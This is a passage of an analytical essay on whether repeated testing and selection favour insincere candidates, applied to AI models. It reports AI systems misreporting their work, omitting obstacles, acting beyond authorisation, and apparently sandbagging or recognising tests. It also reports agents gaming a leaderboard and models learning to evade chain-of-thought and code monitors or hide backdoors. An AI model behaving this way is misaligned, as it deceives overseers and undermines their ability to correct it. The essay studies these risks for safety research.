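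Ratings of day-to-day management, such as organising tasks and showing concern for staff, follow a similar pattern. Self-monitoring correlates at 0.27 with ratings from the manager's peers, 0.18 with ratings from supervisors and 0.06 with ratings from subordinates. This seems to weaken the objection, because subordinates experience the management directly. The gap between peers and subordinates is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between supervisors and subordinates could be due to chance.

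Impression management can influence subordinates too. In three samples with 455 people, subordinates rated high self-monitors as more authentic leaders, with a correlation of 0.26. This is surprising because authenticity means behaving in line with one's own values, while self-monitors adapt to their audience. High self-monitors seem more genuine either because they are sensitive to other people or because they are good at looking genuine. More ratings would not show which explanation is right, but a measure like Benson and colleagues' manager value added could.

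### Parole

A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner before his sentence ends. The objection is weakest here because the board is trying to judge risk rather than fill a job. Charm might help him find work or a room to rent after release, which could keep him out of trouble, but it also helps him convince the board that he is sorry.

Suppose 1,000 men apply for parole and 150 of them score at least 30 on Hare's checklist, matching the 15% of male offenders who do. Suppose also that at each hearing the board releases 45% of these high scorers, because they are better at sounding remorseful, and 30% of the other men. High scorers would make up 21% of the men released at the first hearing.

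More hearings would reduce the share of high scorers among those released, whereas more promotions increase the share of good talkers. This is because a firm's next round considers the people who passed the last one, while a parole board's next hearing considers the people it refused. If all the men the board refused come back for a second and a third hearing with the same chances as before, high scorers make up 18% of everyone released by then, and their share falls towards 15% as the board releases the rest. High scorers still get out sooner, and after three hearings they make up only 8% of the men still inside, most of whom come across badly.

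Parole also offers a better test of later performance than most jobs do, because police and courts record new offences independently of the parole board's opinion. The method Benson and colleagues used for borderline promotions would also work here. If a board judges risk alone, the men it only just decided to release should reoffend equally often, whether or not they are charming. If the charming ones reoffend more, the board has accepted more risk from men it liked. However, reconviction rates would understate reoffending by charming men if they are also better at talking their way out of an arrest.

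## The argument applied to AI models, premise by premise

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared training an AI model to an eight-year-old hiring a chief executive. The child has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child cannot read résumés or check references, so has to rely on a home-made interview or work trial. The money attracts three sorts of applicant. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy for now, or whatever satisfies the letter of the child's instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

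Any test the child devises could let the wrong people through. Asking applicants to explain their plans favours plans that sound good to an eight-year-old. If the child hires the adult whose decisions are most like the child's own, the child gets either a company run with a child's judgement or a schemer who plays along until the job is secure. After a trial period, the child would choose whoever had pleased them most or put the most money in the bank, and a schemer can do both until the trial ends.

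The child stands for the developer, and hiring stands for training, which Cotra describes as a search through many possible models for one that performs well. But training mostly modifies one model a little at a time rather than choosing among candidates. Cotra's own account of how a schemer might arise involves a single model. A developer trains it to design drugs, and early on a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model acquires the goal of understanding them. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is in training. From then on it behaves exactly as a saint would, so that training does not remove the goal. The analogy fits more literally when a developer chooses which of several finished versions to release.

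Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the third sort of applicant in detail. A schemer, in his definition, is a model that understands how its developer is training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He contrasts schemers with three other kinds of model that could do equally well in training:

| Carlsmith's name | Why it performs well | Sincere? |
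|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Its goal is the one that training rewards | Yes |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Its goal is the reward itself | No, if it would behave differently with no reward at stake |
| Schemer | Good behaviour now brings power later | No |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | It has some other goal that happened to produce good results | Yes, though the goal may be harmful |

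Part of Carlsmith's argument for expecting schemers is that a great many goals would lead a model to scheme, because power helps with almost any goal, whereas few would lead it to perform well for the right reasons. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, which he describes as a gut estimate, for a model somewhat better than humans that plans towards goals, understands its situation and has learned on long real-world tasks by standard methods. He also warns that the number of possible schemers might matter little if training favours other models strongly enough. In Bayesian terms, that number raises the prior odds of scheming, but a low pass rate for schemers can still outweigh it.

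Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is less specific about motives, since selection in it depends only on whether a model passes the criteria. This matters because, as Cotra reports, some optimists find the categories of saints, sycophants and schemers too anthropomorphic and expect advanced models to act like tools or from habit, without long-term goals. Even on that view, a model could be insincere if its conduct depended on whether it detected signs of a test.

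As a claim about repeated screening, the argument needs four premises:

1. Developers choose among several candidates, some sincere and some not.
2. Some insincere candidates pass at least as often as sincere ones.
3. The tests share errors, so a candidate that gets past one will probably get past the others.
4. The selection is strong enough to matter.

### Where candidate models come from

Candidate models can differ in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model, but few developers could compare many seeds from the start of pre-training, because each run takes so long and needs so many chips. Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, add almost nothing to its cost, but neighbouring checkpoints usually behave much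 alike. The biggest differences probably come from the recipe, the mixture of data, rewards and settings used in post-training. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users combined several changes of recipe.

Developers also sell several variants of a model at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work. Geekweek's Polish report *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes a third, for ordinary conversation, that followed a week later. OpenAI released all three rather than choosing between them, so they were not a pool of candidates.

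Most of the versions a developer chooses between share one base model, so they are less like ten job applicants than like one applicant interviewed ten times, each time after different coaching. They could still differ in sincerity. A base model has no settled way of behaving, so post-training must produce much of what evaluators care about, and different training methods could produce different dispositions. But if the disposition comes from something all the versions share, such as the base model or a reward they all learned from, they will be either all sincere or all insincere.

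Carlsmith's 25% estimate illustrates the difference, although he meant it for a kind of model that may not exist yet. If ten versions were ten independent draws, the chance that at least one was a schemer would be 94%, and the chance that all ten were would be about one in a million. If all ten took their disposition from the same source, there would be a 25% chance that they were all schemers and a 75% chance that none was. Selection could then neither raise nor lower the chance of choosing a schemer, because all ten versions would have the same disposition.

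### GPT-6.1 Astra

One recent case shows that successive versions of a model can differ in how deceptively they behave. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that on 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less inclined to give up when work became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

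This counts against a simple version of the worry, since a candidate that misreported its actions failed the screen. But testers can find this kind of misreporting by comparing what a model did with what it said it did. As in the example with three types of candidate, screening removes clumsy deceivers first, and a single rejection doesn't show whether any skilled ones got through.

A rejected model also need not leave the contest, unlike a manager who fails to win promotion. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. A developer can keep training a model it has decided not to release, and then evaluate it again. A parole board can also see the same prisoner again, but a developer both coaches the model and judges it.

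Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not make clear whether it was developed from GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

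So OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a fault related to the one that had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1. It compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so these results don't show whether the fault was milder than in GPT-6.1. Evaluation awareness rose, as we would expect if tests remove the candidates that misbehave visibly and leave those that can tell when to behave. We would also expect a rise if more capable models are better at recognising tests, even without selection. Two releases are too few to distinguish these explanations. thezvi suggests that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

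### Whether an insincere model has an advantage

Insincerity may be a handicap. A sincere model only has to do the task, whereas a schemer must also work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later, and keep checking whether to stop. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning could noticeably reduce the model's performance. Developers could increase the handicap by giving models less time, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real chances to misbehave hard to distinguish from traps. Training also works against a schemer's goals before the model understands its situation, because pursuing them loses reward and the model does not yet have a reason to hide them.

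A small handicap gives little protection, though. If insincere models passed each screen 1% less often than sincere ones, it would take 69 screens to halve their odds. Carlsmith allows that the handicap could be negligible next to everything else that affects training. Some insincere models also need not reason about deception at all. Employees tuck in their shirts before entering the boss's office without planning to deceive anyone, and a model could similarly learn to associate certain behaviour with certain surroundings, which would handicap it very little.

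That only lets insincere models match sincere ones. Repeated screening backfires only if some of them do better, most likely by looking better than they are.

Suppose two models each leave faults in one job out of five. One is candid and reports them, while the other is smooth and leaves them out. Evaluators notice a quarter of the omissions, and fail the model when they do. When a model admits a fault, they pass the work half the time. On a faulty job the smooth model then passes 75% of the time and the candid one 50%, which makes 95% and 90% over all jobs. After six such screens the odds of smooth to candid have risen by 38%, and after twenty they have almost tripled. The rule behind these figures is simple:

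omission pays if chance of getting away with it > chance of being forgiven for an admission

A developer can therefore remove the advantage either by checking work more closely or by being more lenient with models that admit their faults. If evaluators noticed 60% of omissions, the smooth model would pass 88% of the time and fall behind. Cotra's examples suggest that closer checking has limits, because a model that pursues approval may respond to penalties by hiding its faults better.

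However, a smooth model can be sincere. If it leaves out its faults whether or not anyone is evaluating it, it is dishonest, but its test results are a fair sample of its conduct, like those of the flattering GPT-4o. So there is a good case that tests can favour models that make their work look better than it is. The case that tests favour schemers is much weaker, because it requires schemers to be smoother than sincere models, and sincere models can be smooth too.

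A model looks safer when it scores badly on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 detected that it was being evaluated and held back, whether or not it chose to, because OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress while one outside group found large improvements. The groups may also have tested different things. But doing badly on purpose is much easier than doing well, and a sincere model has no natural advantage on these tests.

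### Tests with the same weaknesses

Passing many tests means little if the same thing gets a model past all of them. Evaluation awareness is the most obvious source of shared error, since a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them will do better on every test it recognises. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere. Tests can also share errors because developers write many of their own, often after something has gone wrong, and the same incident may shape the next round of training.

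OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one test of this sort, built after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI also trained Astra on similar situations, part of that improvement is the kind that Bob's poster produced in people who didn't speak French.

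An outside test ranked the two models the other way round. Mint reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations. The disagreement is encouraging for testing, since the two evaluations evidently do not share all their errors. UK AISI's role was like that of the auditors in the earlier example, who never sit in on the interviews.

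Monitoring models at work is another check, with different weaknesses. On 20 September, according to Mint, an OpenAI agent meant to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever customers let it use tools. This could catch a model that behaves well only in tests, unless the model also expects to be monitored. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 was even better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

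The premise is partly true. Tests will share errors if one company designs them and the models can recognise when they are being tested. The extent of the shared error depends on how much of the evidence comes from outsiders and from ordinary use.

### How strong the selection is

The public series of releases is short, whereas skilled insincere candidates in the three-type model needed fourteen stages to bring the insincere share back to its starting level. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists eight recent documents, five of them about relatives of GPT-6. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which appeared four weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Counting updates, OpenAI released at least six models in this line between early September and late November. But most were variants for different uses, and a variant counts as a further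 stage only if it replaces another.

The stronger selection happens inside the company before a release, when developers compare versions and keep the best. Suppose 10% of versions are insincere, test scores follow a bell curve, and the developer releases the version with the highest score. The table shows the chance that this version is insincere if insincere versions score half a standard deviation higher or lower on average than sincere ones. In the last column, all versions share the same disposition, sincere or insincere.

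| Versions compared | Insincere versions score higher | Insincere versions score lower | All versions share one disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 27% | 3% | 10% |

Stronger selection improves or worsens the result depending on whether sincere or insincere versions score higher, and makes no difference if all the versions are alike. When insincere versions score higher, each tenfold increase in the number of versions adds eight or nine percentage points to the chance of releasing one. Real cases probably lie between the columns. If each version had its own disposition only one time in five, and insincere versions scored higher, the chance would be 12% with ten versions and 13% with a hundred. This intermediate case seems more plausible to me than the first column, because most candidates share a base model and many share most of their post-training.

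The scores in these comparisons need not come from safety tests. Developers spend much of their effort on making models more capable, and selecting for capability also favours traits that tend to accompany it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a possible example, since the persistence that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to carry on without permission. If Carlsmith is right that scheming reduces performance, selection for capability would disfavour schemers.

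Successive AI releases can also build on each other. The six-level firm could never have better talkers at the top than those it had hired, but a new AI model usually starts from the weights, data or recipe of the last one, much as successful laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation pass on their methods. Each round of training adds new variation, and selection can then favour versions that are better at passing tests than any before. Developers also use each round to correct faults they have found, which firms seldom manage with their directors, so inheritance can reduce the problem as well as worsen it.

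### How models differ from job candidates

Some of what drives the human version of the problem is missing for AI models, and developers have some tools that employers lack.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | Last decades, with new judges at each level | Developers replace most versions within months or years |
| Self-selection | People choose whether to apply | The developer creates every candidate |
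| Fear of exposure | Lying risks dismissal and disgrace | Retraining or withdrawal, which deters only a model that anticipates it |
| Exact copies | Impossible | As many as the developer wants |
| Repeat tests | Slow, and the candidate remembers them | Cheap, and each copy can start without memory of the last |
| Access to internals | Very little | Complete access to the weights, with a limited understanding of them |

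AI models don't choose whether to become candidates, so there is no equivalent of the scrupulous people who, in Hayek's account, stay away from cruel work, or of the students who may choose business because they are ruthless. The developer is responsible for a bad pool. This makes the pool easier to change, since a developer that finds too many insincere candidates can alter the training process. It can also watch candidates develop, whereas an employer meets them only as adults.

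Fear of exposure deters some people from lying at work. The nearest equivalent for a model would be the prospect of retraining. In Cotra's story, that prospect encourages deception, because the model behaves well to protect its goal and so becomes harder to catch. Carlsmith doubts that this strategy would work reliably, because training keeps adjusting a model even while it performs well, and the goal it was protecting might change anyway.

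Because AI models can be copied exactly, developers can come close to carrying out the thought experiment that defines sincerity. They can give one copy a task with signs that it is a test, give another copy the same task without those signs, and compare the results. A firm cannot do this with a manager, who has only one career and remembers earlier interviews. The comparison depends on how well developers disguise the second test, since a model that suspects a test in both cases will behave the same in both.

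Developers can easily run a test thousands of times, so a mediocre model will rarely pass by luck. But repetition does not remove errors that the runs share, so a developer with very precise scores from one kind of test is in the same position as the firm with an unlimited number of interviewers.

Access to a model's internals could provide a test with quite different weaknesses from behavioural tests, because a model that controls its behaviour may not control every trace of how it produced that behaviour. Cotra wrote in 2021 that developers usually know very little about the inner workings of their models, and Carlsmith assumed in his report that they would lack strong tools for understanding them. If such tools become reliable, developers will be able to examine how a model produces its behaviour, which promotion boards have never been able to do with candidates.

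Copying also makes each mistake larger. At the pass rates in the main three-type example, about three in every hundred people at the top of a firm with six promotion stages would be insincere, and the other 97 could limit the damage. A developer, however, may release a single version to all its users. According to Geekweek, OpenAI made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October. The share of insincere models among the survivors therefore matters less to a developer than the chance that the one it releases is insincere.

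## Rejecting a model and trying again until one passes

When one candidate passes many tests, each pass multiplies the odds in its favour, as in the three-type model. If a developer instead puts many candidates through one test and releases the first that passes, the released model has passed only once, and the other candidates' failures may or may not be evidence about it.

Published safety reports mostly describe many tests of one candidate model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic workplaces and communicates with other agents when it should not. It also includes evaluations by two outside groups, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Repeating a test on the same model can also reveal faults that one run misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*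 (2026) collected many answers to each question from the same models under the same settings. Models with similar scores on an ordinary safety test differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed.

Such reports say much less about the versions a developer rejected along the way.

### Why the number of attempts may not matter

Matt MacDermott's March 2025 essay gives an example in which one training idea in ten produces an aligned model and the test for alignment is right 90% of the time. A developer who discards every model that fails and releases the first one that passes has a 50% chance of releasing an aligned model.

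One might expect this chance to fall as the developer keeps trying, because each attempt is another opportunity for a misaligned model to slip through. But each attempt is also another opportunity to find an aligned one. Any given model fails with probability 0.82, so the chances that the first pass comes on attempt k are

aligned: 0.82ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.09
misaligned: 0.82ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.09

If the models are independent draws and the developer knows that 10% of its ideas work, a model that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. The earlier failures reduce the chances of an aligned model passing on that attempt and of a misaligned model doing so by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

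More attempts cost more. The developer needs 5.6 attempts on average, so it discards 4.6 models for each one it releases. A published reply to MacDermott uses the example of training runs that cost $10 billion each, at which price the discarded models would cost about $46 billion. If the developer could afford only three runs, there would be a 55% chance that all three models failed. Only about 1.2% of models that fail are aligned, so if the developer released one of them anyway, its overall chance of releasing an aligned model would be 23%.

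Nobody knows the real pass rates. *Misalignment classifiers* explains that they are hard to establish partly because whether an action counts as intentional misalignment depends on the model as well as on what it did. One model may fail a test of dangerous abilities by mistake and another on purpose, and their transcripts could look the same. A developer could train some models to have known faults and count how many the test catches, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

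### When the ideas work or fail together

A commenter on MacDermott's essay objected that training ideas are unlikely to be independent, because many would work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none would if it turns out to be hard. A commenter on the reply added that the ideas come from people who talk to each other, or from the same person, and that successive training runs may differ in only a few settings.

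Take the extreme case, in which there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. The test is the same as before. Each failure is now evidence about every other model, including the one that eventually passes. A failure is nine times as likely if the ideas don't work as if they do, so it cancels out one pass:

odds of aligned to misaligned = (1 ÷ 9) × 9^(passes − failures)

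If the first model passes, the odds are 1:1, or 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the odds return to the original 1:9, or 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the odds are 1:81, or about 1.2%.

Reality is probably less extreme. The middle column of the table assumes a one-in-six chance that half of the ideas work and a five-in-six chance that only one in 50 does, so the average is still 10%.

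| Attempt on which a model first passes | Ideas independent | Ideas partly linked | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 50% | 16% | Practically 0% |

In the middle column the chance never falls below about 15.5%, because even if alignment is hard, a few ideas work and the test helps find them. MacDermott made a similar point in reply to the first commenter. He agreed that testing matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

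A developer therefore has to count its failures, and outsiders need to see the count. Suppose that all the ideas work or none do, and the developer is willing to make up to ten attempts. If it announces only that its model passed, an outsider should put the chance that the model is aligned at about 15%. This is because even if no idea works, at least one of ten misaligned models will pass 65% of the time. If the developer instead tested ten versions and reported that six passed and four failed, the chance would be 90%. The count would make no difference if the ideas were independent and the 10% figure were certain, but a developer cannot be sure of either.

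When the same model is retested until it passes, the candidates are as closely linked as possible. If each run of the test has fresh chance errors, ten tries give the same 15%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports AI agents doing this. The agents were inventing training methods to reduce faults such as flattery and deception in small language models, and a leaderboard ranked the methods by their test scores. Of 1,601 methods, monitoring flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one of those reached the top three.

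OpenAI did report one failure, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that OpenAI may train the rejected model's base further and that later models could come from it. A successor made that way would not be an independent draw. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access limits the harm a model can do during training, but it gives little reason to expect the next candidate to have different dispositions.

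We can't work out from either fact how likely GPT-6.2 Astra is to be aligned, since nobody knows how accurate OpenAI's tests are or what else the company changed. But the earlier failure should somewhat lower our confidence that the model is aligned, particularly as GPT-6.2 had a related fault.

### Picking the best, patching failures and leaking results

MacDermott's developer releases any model that passes. If a model fails, the developer draws the next one at random from its list of ideas. He acknowledges that developers of ordinary machine-learning systems instead usually want the highest score they can get, and that they use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

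Choosing the highest scorer helps when the developer compares few versions. Suppose the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the pass rates in the example. Suppose also that one idea in a hundred produces a misaligned model that exploits a flaw in the test and outscores everything else. These exploiters are among the 10% of misaligned models that pass, so a developer who releases any model that passes still has a 50% chance of an aligned one. The highest scorer is aligned 53% of the time among ten versions and 65% among thirty. The figure falls to 36% among a hundred versions and to 5% among three hundred, where the search will almost certainly find an exploiter. This is another case of the extremal Goodhart effect, and it depends on how many versions the developer compares, which has no effect in MacDermott's example.

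Even if no model exploits anything, the highest score is subject to the winner's curse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for the best of their roughly 150 methods for each fault. They chose among the leading methods using a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. They then measured the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use its results to make any choices. The chosen methods still beat the untrained model on almost every fault. However, when the agents had optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

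Using the last score to choose the next idea is riskier when the developer patches the model that failed. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails the test there is a very similar misaligned model that passes it. A small patch could then turn a failure into a pass without making the model aligned. If the developer patched every failure like this, it would always end up releasing its first model, and the chance of alignment would be the original 10%. Even occasional patching is costly:

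| Share of failures that the developer patches instead of discarding | Chance that the released model is aligned |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One in ten | 35% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 10% |

Patches that removed the cause of a failure would do better than this, but the developer might not be able to tell whether its patch had done so.

Earlier scores can also make the candidates more alike. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study shared a forum and could copy each other's successes. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and on power-seeking 95% used the same family of techniques. In a comparison with one run of each kind, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it. Sharing results seems to have helped, but 150 methods this similar contain far fewer than 150 independent ideas.

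Finally, test results can leak into training. Ten of the 39 cheating attempts involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. Leaks need not be deliberate. OpenAI, for example, used clicks from users both to train GPT-4o and to test it. Suppose a leak raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30% and leaves that of aligned models at 90%. A model that passes is then aligned only 25% of the time. The test otherwise looks much the same from the outside, so the developer may take the higher pass rate as good news.

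### Where training ends and testing begins

MacDermott's 10% for training against the test depends on the test being easy to get round. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reviews experiments in which some models learned to evade their detectors and others did not. In one, by the research group FAR, a lie detector read a model's internal activity, and people rating the model's answers preferred the lies it missed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by one common form of reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. So training against a good enough detector can produce honesty. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise predicts that training against a detector will be more useful if the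 detector is more robust.

The published reply to MacDermott goes further. Since ordinary training already rewards many rough measures of alignment, every developer trains on some measures and keeps others for testing, and has to decide which to use for what. Bayes' rule applies whatever it decides:

odds after the test = odds that training produces × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

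Training on a test usually lowers the ratio of the aligned pass rate to the misaligned pass rate, but it may raise the odds that training produces an aligned model. The developer should compare the product of the odds and the ratio with and without training on the test. If the test is held back, the product is 1:9 × 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but also raises the pass rate of misaligned models to 45%. The product is then 2:3 × 2, which gives a 57% chance, and the developer needs only 1.6 attempts on average. If training raised the share to just 20%, the chance would be 33%, and holding the test back would be better.

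The reply gives a reason why training on a test could raise the share of aligned models by so much. A model early in training may be too weak to fool a test that a stronger model could easily fool, and the values it acquires at that point may persist. If so, the best time to train on a test is before the model can cheat on it, and the best tests to hold back from training are those that still work on clever models. But a badly chosen measure can lower the share. For example, rewarding models for reporting few mistakes might favour a misaligned model that never admits any over a mostly aligned one with small faults, much as the evaluators favoured the smooth model over the candid one.

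The reply also suggests that a good test is better used to identify and drop bad training ideas than to discard models one by one. If an idea always produces the same kind of model, and the test's errors differ from run to run, three small trial runs that all pass would put the odds that the idea works at 81:1. The developer can then train its expensive model with that idea. This depends on small models being a good guide to large ones, which is doubtful if large ones are better at recognising tests.

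### What a second test adds

MacDermott writes that a few decent detectors could together do as well as one very good one, if they are independent. In his example, passing a second test with independent errors multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine again, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. The developer has to train about 11 models to find one that passes both tests, compared with 5.6 for a single test. If only 1% of models were aligned and each pass doubled the odds, a model would need seven independent passes to have a better than 50% chance of being aligned.

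If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 50%. If it repeats the first test's result half the time and gives an independent one the rest of the time, the chance is 63%, much closer to 50% than to 90%.

The second test will share more errors with the first if the developer trained on something similar to both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that what matters is how closely the failures of the test measures correlate with those of the training measures. It cites a suggestion by the researcher Neel Nanda about training against a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If the developer leaves the probe unchanged during training, it can probably build a new one afterwards that still works. If it keeps rebuilding the probe during training, the model may lose any internal trace that a probe could read, and all later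 probes would fail.

Tests with different weaknesses can also be hard to cheat at the same time. The same post describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide backdoors, or deliberate security holes, in code. When a monitor read only the code, the model learned to write subtler backdoors. When the only monitor also read the model's reasoning, the model learned to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When both monitors were used, the model could not use its reasoning to hide backdoors better without setting off the monitor that read the reasoning. The experiment used one model from 2025 and a small set of monitors, so it is limited evidence about stronger models.

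A second test remains independent only while the developer learns little from it. If the developer redesigns its training each time a model fails the second test, it is using that test to choose training methods, as it did with the first, and will need a third test to check the result.

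## Measured effects of selecting AI models by their test results

Most published measurements mix the effects of selection with those of training. The clearest record of selection alone comes from a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how much people like their answers.

### Publishing the best of many variants

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents, as chess ratings do.

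Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of about two million of these contests. They found that the site let a few companies enter several unnamed variants of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. By their count, Meta entered 27 such variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google entered 10. Meta entered another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic laboratories entered none. Choosing which score to publish does not change the variants, so any gain from that choice is an effect of selection.

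Part of that gain is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other developers' models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, two copies of one model will differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. On the same assumption, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average.

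They also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in their internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. A company that publishes the higher of two such scores gets a model that people like better, but also an inflated estimate of how much better it is, as the winner's curse predicts.

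Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by trying more variants, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, although trying more variants cannot lower the expected gain. Both figures are well above what luck alone would add, because the simulated variants also differed in strength. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival that entered only one model.

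The researchers did not test whether the winning variants were worse at anything else, so we can't tell whether this selection harmed users. It could have, since votes measure how much people like an answer, and a flattering model like the GPT-4o update would probably have done well. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to users less often than rival models. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anybody's opinion of the site.

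The same paper also measured the effect of training a model on Arena conversations. As their share of the training examples rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Each private variant collects more of these questions from users. When the researchers went from one variant to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company with 27 variants can therefore both select among them and collect material for training the next ones.

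### Using the same test many times

For years, thousands of image recognition researchers tested their programs on the same few collections of labelled photographs and kept whatever scored well. Researchers in the field worried that this might favour programs that suited those particular photographs, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested whether repeated use of the same test sets had inflated accuracy scores. They built new test sets for two popular image collections, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new photographs, but later models lost the least, even though their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests. Each percentage point gained on an old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly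 harder photographs rather than to reuse of the old tests.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on some of the test data while the organisers hold back the rest. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes this as a study of a hundred competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) expresses deep surprise at such results and reports that the public rankings predicted the rankings on the hidden data remarkably well.

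Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of selecting models by their test scores. They trained 36,000 small models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as how much each training step changes the weights. They then picked the best version once by its test score and once by its score on separate data set aside for this purpose. Picking by the test inflated the score on all five tasks, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Both methods picked the same version in over 40% of runs on the image tasks, but in only about one run in eight on the language task that they report most fully. The ranking of the models barely changed when they used the test to pick the best version of every model.

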